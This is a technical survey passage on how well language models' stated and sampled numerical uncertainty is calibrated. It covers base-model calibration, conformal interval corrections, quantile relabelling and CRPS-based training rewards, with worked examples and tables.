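Sampling collapses after instruction tuning, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models' sampled answers to open-ended questions can be well calibrated. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. A calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree.

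Their explanation starts from the training of base models, which minimises the logarithmic score of the next token, a proper scoring rule. Suppose that on questions where 80% of a model's samples agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. If we treat each question as a choice between the common answer and all others, the average logarithmic score is 0.78. Lowering the probability of the common answer to 60% would reduce the score to 0.67. If the model could easily learn this correction, training would already have made it, so a well-trained base model should have no such errors left.

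The argument works only if the correction is easy to learn. To lower the right probabilities from the first token onwards, the model must be able to predict which answer it will probably give and how often. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration wherever a base model can easily predict its own distribution of answers before it begins to write. When they tested this, base models were calibrated on various sets of questions. Instruction tuning disrupted the calibration, as expected, because tuning no longer simply minimises the logarithmic score on ordinary text. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted it, because a model can't easily predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

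This need not conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that base models sample poorly from a distribution given in the prompt, because the tasks are different. To sample from a requested distribution, a model has to turn an unusual instruction into token probabilities, which it has seldom had to do in training. To answer a factual question, it only has to continue the text as its training data would.

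This calibration has limits because the theory concerns how closely a model's answers follow its training data. If most of the relevant text repeats a false figure for a city's population, a base model can reproduce that text perfectly and still be confidently wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also tests only one kind of calibration, whether the share of samples that give the most common answer matches how often that answer is right. Using this test on numbers would require a rule for which figures count as the same answer, and the result would not reflect how far away the other answers were. A base model could pass even if the outer quantiles of its samples were much too close together. Rank histograms of a base model's numerical answers would test the full distribution.

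### Two kinds of uncertainty

The mixed results make more sense if we separate variation in a population from a model's doubt about a fact. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful. Even a model that is certain "hateful" is the majority label should state that 40% of annotators disagree. Ni and colleagues make the same distinction between predicting disagreement and being calibrated about one's own answers. Surveys and human choices mostly test how well a model predicts disagreement. FermiEval tests calibration about the model's own answers, because each question has one answer and any spread should reflect the model's doubt.

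Stating a population's distribution has an advantage over sampling from it. Books and websites report survey results, average heights and the shares of people who hold various opinions, so a model can learn such distributions as facts and write them down. To produce the same distribution by sampling, the model would have to answer differently from call to call, which instruction tuning discourages.

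No text written before a model existed reports how often that model is wrong about a quantity such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. When the model states an interval, it may instead imitate the ranges that people write, which are often too narrow. Its token probabilities come more directly from training with a proper scoring rule. Instruction tuning distorts these probabilities, but some of the original information can survive, as the temperature adjustment for GPT-4 showed.

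This account fits the results, but one half of it has stronger evidence than the other. Several studies with many models support the claim that, for populations, describing a distribution works better than sampling from it, even allowing for prompts that asked for best guesses. The evidence that token probabilities express doubt about numbers better than stated distributions do comes mainly from one small model, on questions whose answers were powers of ten. A simpler explanation is that the token probabilities on FermiEval were spread so widely that their intervals contained more of the answers regardless of what the model knew. An evaluator could test this by checking whether the distributions were wider on questions with larger errors.

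An evaluator could use the groups in OPENESTIMATE to test both halves of this account on the same model. For example, the weights of individual adults with diabetes and a certain level of blood mercury form a population distribution, while the group's average weight is a single number that the model is unsure about. The evaluator could collect stated quantiles, repeated answers and token probabilities for both. If the account is right, stated quantiles should do best for individual weights, and token probabilities should do relatively better for the average.

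Any advantage of token probabilities may also be limited to direct answers, because after written reasoning they describe only the doubt that remains.

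## Correcting miscalibrated distributions

An evaluator who knows how far a model's intervals missed on past questions can widen the model's new intervals accordingly. This works whether the model stated the intervals or the evaluator computed them from repeated answers or token probabilities. Other methods correct the whole distribution or train the model on a proper scoring rule.

### Widening intervals by past misses

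The usual correction for intervals is *split conformal prediction*. Epstein and colleagues applied it to FermiEval, using a version that Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for nine percentages, and the evaluator looks up the true values. For each question, the evaluator calculates

s = max(l − y, y − u),

where l and u are the bounds and y is the true value. If y is outside the interval, s is its distance from the nearer bound. If y is inside, s is that distance with a minus sign. The invented results are:

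| Interval | True value | s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 27 | −3 |
| 40 to 46 | 49 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 55 to 65 | 54 | 1 |
| 30 to 38 | 44 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 70 to 80 | 75 | −5 |
| 60 to 66 | 55 | 5 |
| 15 to 21 | 23 | 2 |

Only four of the nine intervals contain the true value. With n past questions and a nominal level of 1 − α, the evaluator takes the kth smallest value of s, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest value is 5. The evaluator extends every new interval by 5 points at each end, so 32 to 40 becomes 27 to 45. If the original intervals had been too wide, the chosen value would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed the new intervals.

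The reasoning is the same as for rank histograms. If the new question is like the old ones, its s is equally likely to have any rank among the ten values. The extended interval contains the true value if s has one of the eight lowest ranks, which has a probability of 80%. Romano and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two values of s are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof doesn't depend on the model or the shape of its distributions, so the correction works whether or not the perception-tunnel hypothesis explains the narrow intervals.

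Higher levels need more questions, because k can't exceed n. The minimum is 9 questions for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee requires the questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It doesn't hold if an evaluator fits the correction on history questions and applies it to medical ones, or if the model changes between fitting and applying the correction.

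Forecasting conditions also drift, so Asch and colleagues updated their correction of AI weather forecasts after each outcome. For 90% intervals, the padding increases by 0.9η when the outcome falls outside the interval (a miss) and decreases by 0.1η when it falls inside (a hit), where η is a step size. These changes cancel out only if there are nine hits for every miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% as long as the padding stays within limits. Coverage can still be poor in a particular month when the long-run average is good, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also reports the worst coverage error within shorter periods.

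The guarantee holds on average across questions, but not necessarily within particular groups of them. On extreme days, with values above the 95th percentile for the place and date, Asch and colleagues' correction improved average coverage but still left it too low, especially for precipitation.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage across these sets as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 90% intervals, the standard deviation is therefore about 3.0 percentage points with 100 calibration questions and 0.9 points with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 as enough for most purposes.

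Finally, the distances need a common scale, since adding 5 to every interval makes no sense when some are percentages and others are populations. Epstein and colleagues could add the same number of powers of ten to every interval. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) instead divided each error by the width of the stated interval. The paper asked eleven models for 95% intervals for 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs. Coverage was only 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort, but after the correction it was close to 95% for most groups of questions.

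By Hobor and colleagues' formula, their correction typically makes intervals 4 to 10 times as wide, not 2 to 5 times as they describe. Each new interval extends q times the stated width on either side of the model's estimate, where q is the chosen quantile of the error ratios and was typically between 2 and 5. They fitted each correction on at most 30 questions. At the 95% level, the largest of 30 ratios determines q, so one very bad answer could widen every interval in the group. Their recommended minimum of 15 questions is too few for the guarantee at that level.

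*TEMPER* (2026) compares the two kinds of correction on a time-series model rather than a language model. The model's original 90% intervals covered 54.2% of outcomes. Adding a fixed margin around the median raised coverage to 83.3%, with an average interval width of 21.9%. Scaling the stated widths raised coverage to 95.8%, with a narrower average width of 17.7%. The test used only 24 forecasts, so the two corrections differ in coverage by just three forecasts.

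### FermiEval after correction

Epstein and colleagues report interval scores before and after the correction for three models. The averages, where lower is better, are:

| Nominal level | Original | Corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction in the paper's abstract matches the 99% result for GPT-4o mini alone (from 237.6 to 109.0). After the correction, coverage was close to the nominal level for all three models.

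Because the models were so overconfident, a large reduction in the average score was almost certain. Extending every interval by a small amount d at both ends adds 2d to its width but reduces the penalty by (2/α)d wherever the interval still misses the true value. This lowers the average score until the share of misses falls to α, which is about where the conformal correction stops. The size of the reduction therefore shows how poor the original intervals were, without measuring how informative the corrected ones are.

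The corrected intervals may be too wide to be useful. At the 99% level with 500 training questions, the fifth-largest distance determines the correction, so five unit mistakes or errors in the answer key could widen every interval. If 1% of the answers still fall outside their intervals, the penalties raise the score by only twice the average distance of those misses. A score of 119 then means that the intervals are dozens of powers of ten wide, or that the remaining misses are dozens of powers of ten away. Most answers in the question collection are between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Comparing the corrected intervals with one fixed interval for all questions would show how much information the corrected intervals still contain.

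### Relabelling the quantiles

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the whole distribution by changing the levels of its quantiles. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below a model's 0.95 quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 0.8 quantiles. Let F be the model's original CDF and R(p) the share of past questions on which the PIT was at most p. The corrected CDF is then R(F(x)). They recommend using isotonic regression to fit R as a smoothed curve that never falls. When they applied the correction to Bayesian linear regression, calibration error fell on six of eight datasets and rose slightly on the other two.

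Relabelling can't extend a distribution beyond the values it already covers. In the example, the correct 0.95 quantile lies above the stated one, but if the model gave no higher quantile, relabelling can't determine how far above. If all of a model's sampled answers are identical, relabelling leaves them identical, whereas the conformal correction can still add a margin around them.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) corrects the scores that language models give when they judge texts, by matching quantiles of the judge's scores to quantiles of human scores. If 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 2 or lower, the method changes the judge's 3s to 2s. Unlike Kuleshov and colleagues' correction, this method matches two distributions over many texts and doesn't check each text's predictive distribution against an outcome.

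Subasic and colleagues tested the method with four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with scores from 1 to 5. The median error fell by 31% to 0.53 points, and the distance between the two distributions of scores fell by 28%. But the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, across all the methods they compared. An increasing map can't improve the judge's ranking of the texts, and even a judge that scored at random could be corrected to roughly match the human distribution of scores. The correction and all the other methods worked poorly on BiGGen Bench, where the scoring criteria differ from item to item.

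### Training on the CRPS

A proper score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this for yes/no confidence by subtracting the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* trains models on numeric questions with a Distribution-Aware Reward. The model answers each question 12 times, and the ordinary CRPS estimator scores the 12 answers as one distribution. Each answer's reward is the CRPS of the other 11 answers minus the CRPS of all 12. The method needs only the true value for each question, not a known distribution, unlike training a model to sample what it states.

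In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of all three answers together is 0.89.

| Answer | CRPS of the other two | Reward | Reward based on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

The answer 8 has the largest error, but it is the only one above the true value, and it receives the same reward as 4. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.28, from each answer's reward, so 4 and 8 become more likely and 3 becomes less likely. A reward based on squared error would be lowest for 8. Such a reward is highest when every answer equals the expected value, so training with it removes the spread in the model's answers.

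In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained to predict properties of computer code and molecules. The table compares the CRPS, rescaled within each dataset, with supervised fine-tuning (imitating correct answers) and the squared-error reward, which scores each answer separately.

| Quantity | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of GPU code | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
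| Memory use of Python programs | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

The averaged answers also became more accurate. For hydration energy, the root-mean-square error was 2.36, compared with 2.76 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.56 with the squared-error reward. For running time, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.66, compared with 0.61 and 0.60.

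The evidence on calibration is weaker. After a further correction that rescaled the variances for all three methods, the average coverage error of 90% intervals was 0.03, compared with 0.15 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 for the squared-error reward. Because of that correction, these figures don't show that training alone produced calibrated distributions. For running time, the reward increased the share of examples where the range of answers contained the true value from 37.7% to 53.6%. The range of twelve draws from a calibrated distribution would contain it 85% of the time (11 in 13), so the answers were still much too close together. The ordinary estimator's bias towards narrow distributions may contribute slightly to this.

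### What a corrected interval shows about the model

A conformal correction makes the model and correction together reliable on similar questions, but it doesn't change the model's own answers. If the model gave its narrowest intervals on the questions where it was most wrong, those intervals will still be the narrowest after adding 5 points to each end. Scaling the intervals has the same limitation, because a very narrow interval can still be too narrow when made five times wider.

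Estimating which cases are hard can make corrected intervals narrower on average at about the same coverage. Romano and colleagues simulated data whose spread varied widely and aimed for 90% coverage. Corrected intervals of constant width covered 91.4% of outcomes and were 2.91 units wide. Intervals that started from estimated quantiles, and so varied in width with the difficulty of the case, covered 91.1% and averaged 1.99 units.

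Interval scores are a better guide to models' knowledge once the models have the same coverage. For example, a correction could bring the best three models in Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test close to 90% coverage on similar questions. The remaining differences in score would then show which model had the best knowledge. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the width of a conformal interval to measure a judge's uncertainty. The width helps a user identify which scores to doubt only if it varies with the judge's errors.

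A correction can also hide a bias. On health questions, Hobor and colleagues' models gave a median estimate of 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%. Their correction extends the interval equally both ways, although the error is mostly in one direction. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects each bound separately, which would mainly raise the upper bound for these questions.

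Training can make the spread of a model's answers better reflect difficulty, because it changes the answers. With the Distribution-Aware Reward, the spread followed the size of the errors more closely than with either alternative.

### Checks on fresh questions

Coverage on the questions used to fit a correction is not evidence that the correction works. In the example with nine percentages, the extended intervals contain eight of the nine true values by construction. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend checking calibration on data used neither to train the model nor to fit the correction.

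The evaluator should measure coverage again on those fresh questions at every level in use, and plot a PIT or rank histogram if full distributions are available. They should also check coverage separately by subject and for narrow and wide intervals, since the guarantee doesn't apply to such groups. Finally, they should compare the interval score or CRPS with a simple baseline's to see whether the corrected distributions are still informative.

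After training, the new test questions should include subjects the model wasn't trained on. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of questions it was trained on, but an average of 0.21 on six other datasets. A new model version, prompt or temperature requires new calibration questions as well as new tests.

The correction has sampling error, as the test does, but it adds little to the total error if there are enough calibration questions. For 90% intervals tested on 200 fresh questions, fitting the correction on 1,000 calibration questions raises the standard error of the measured coverage from 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points.
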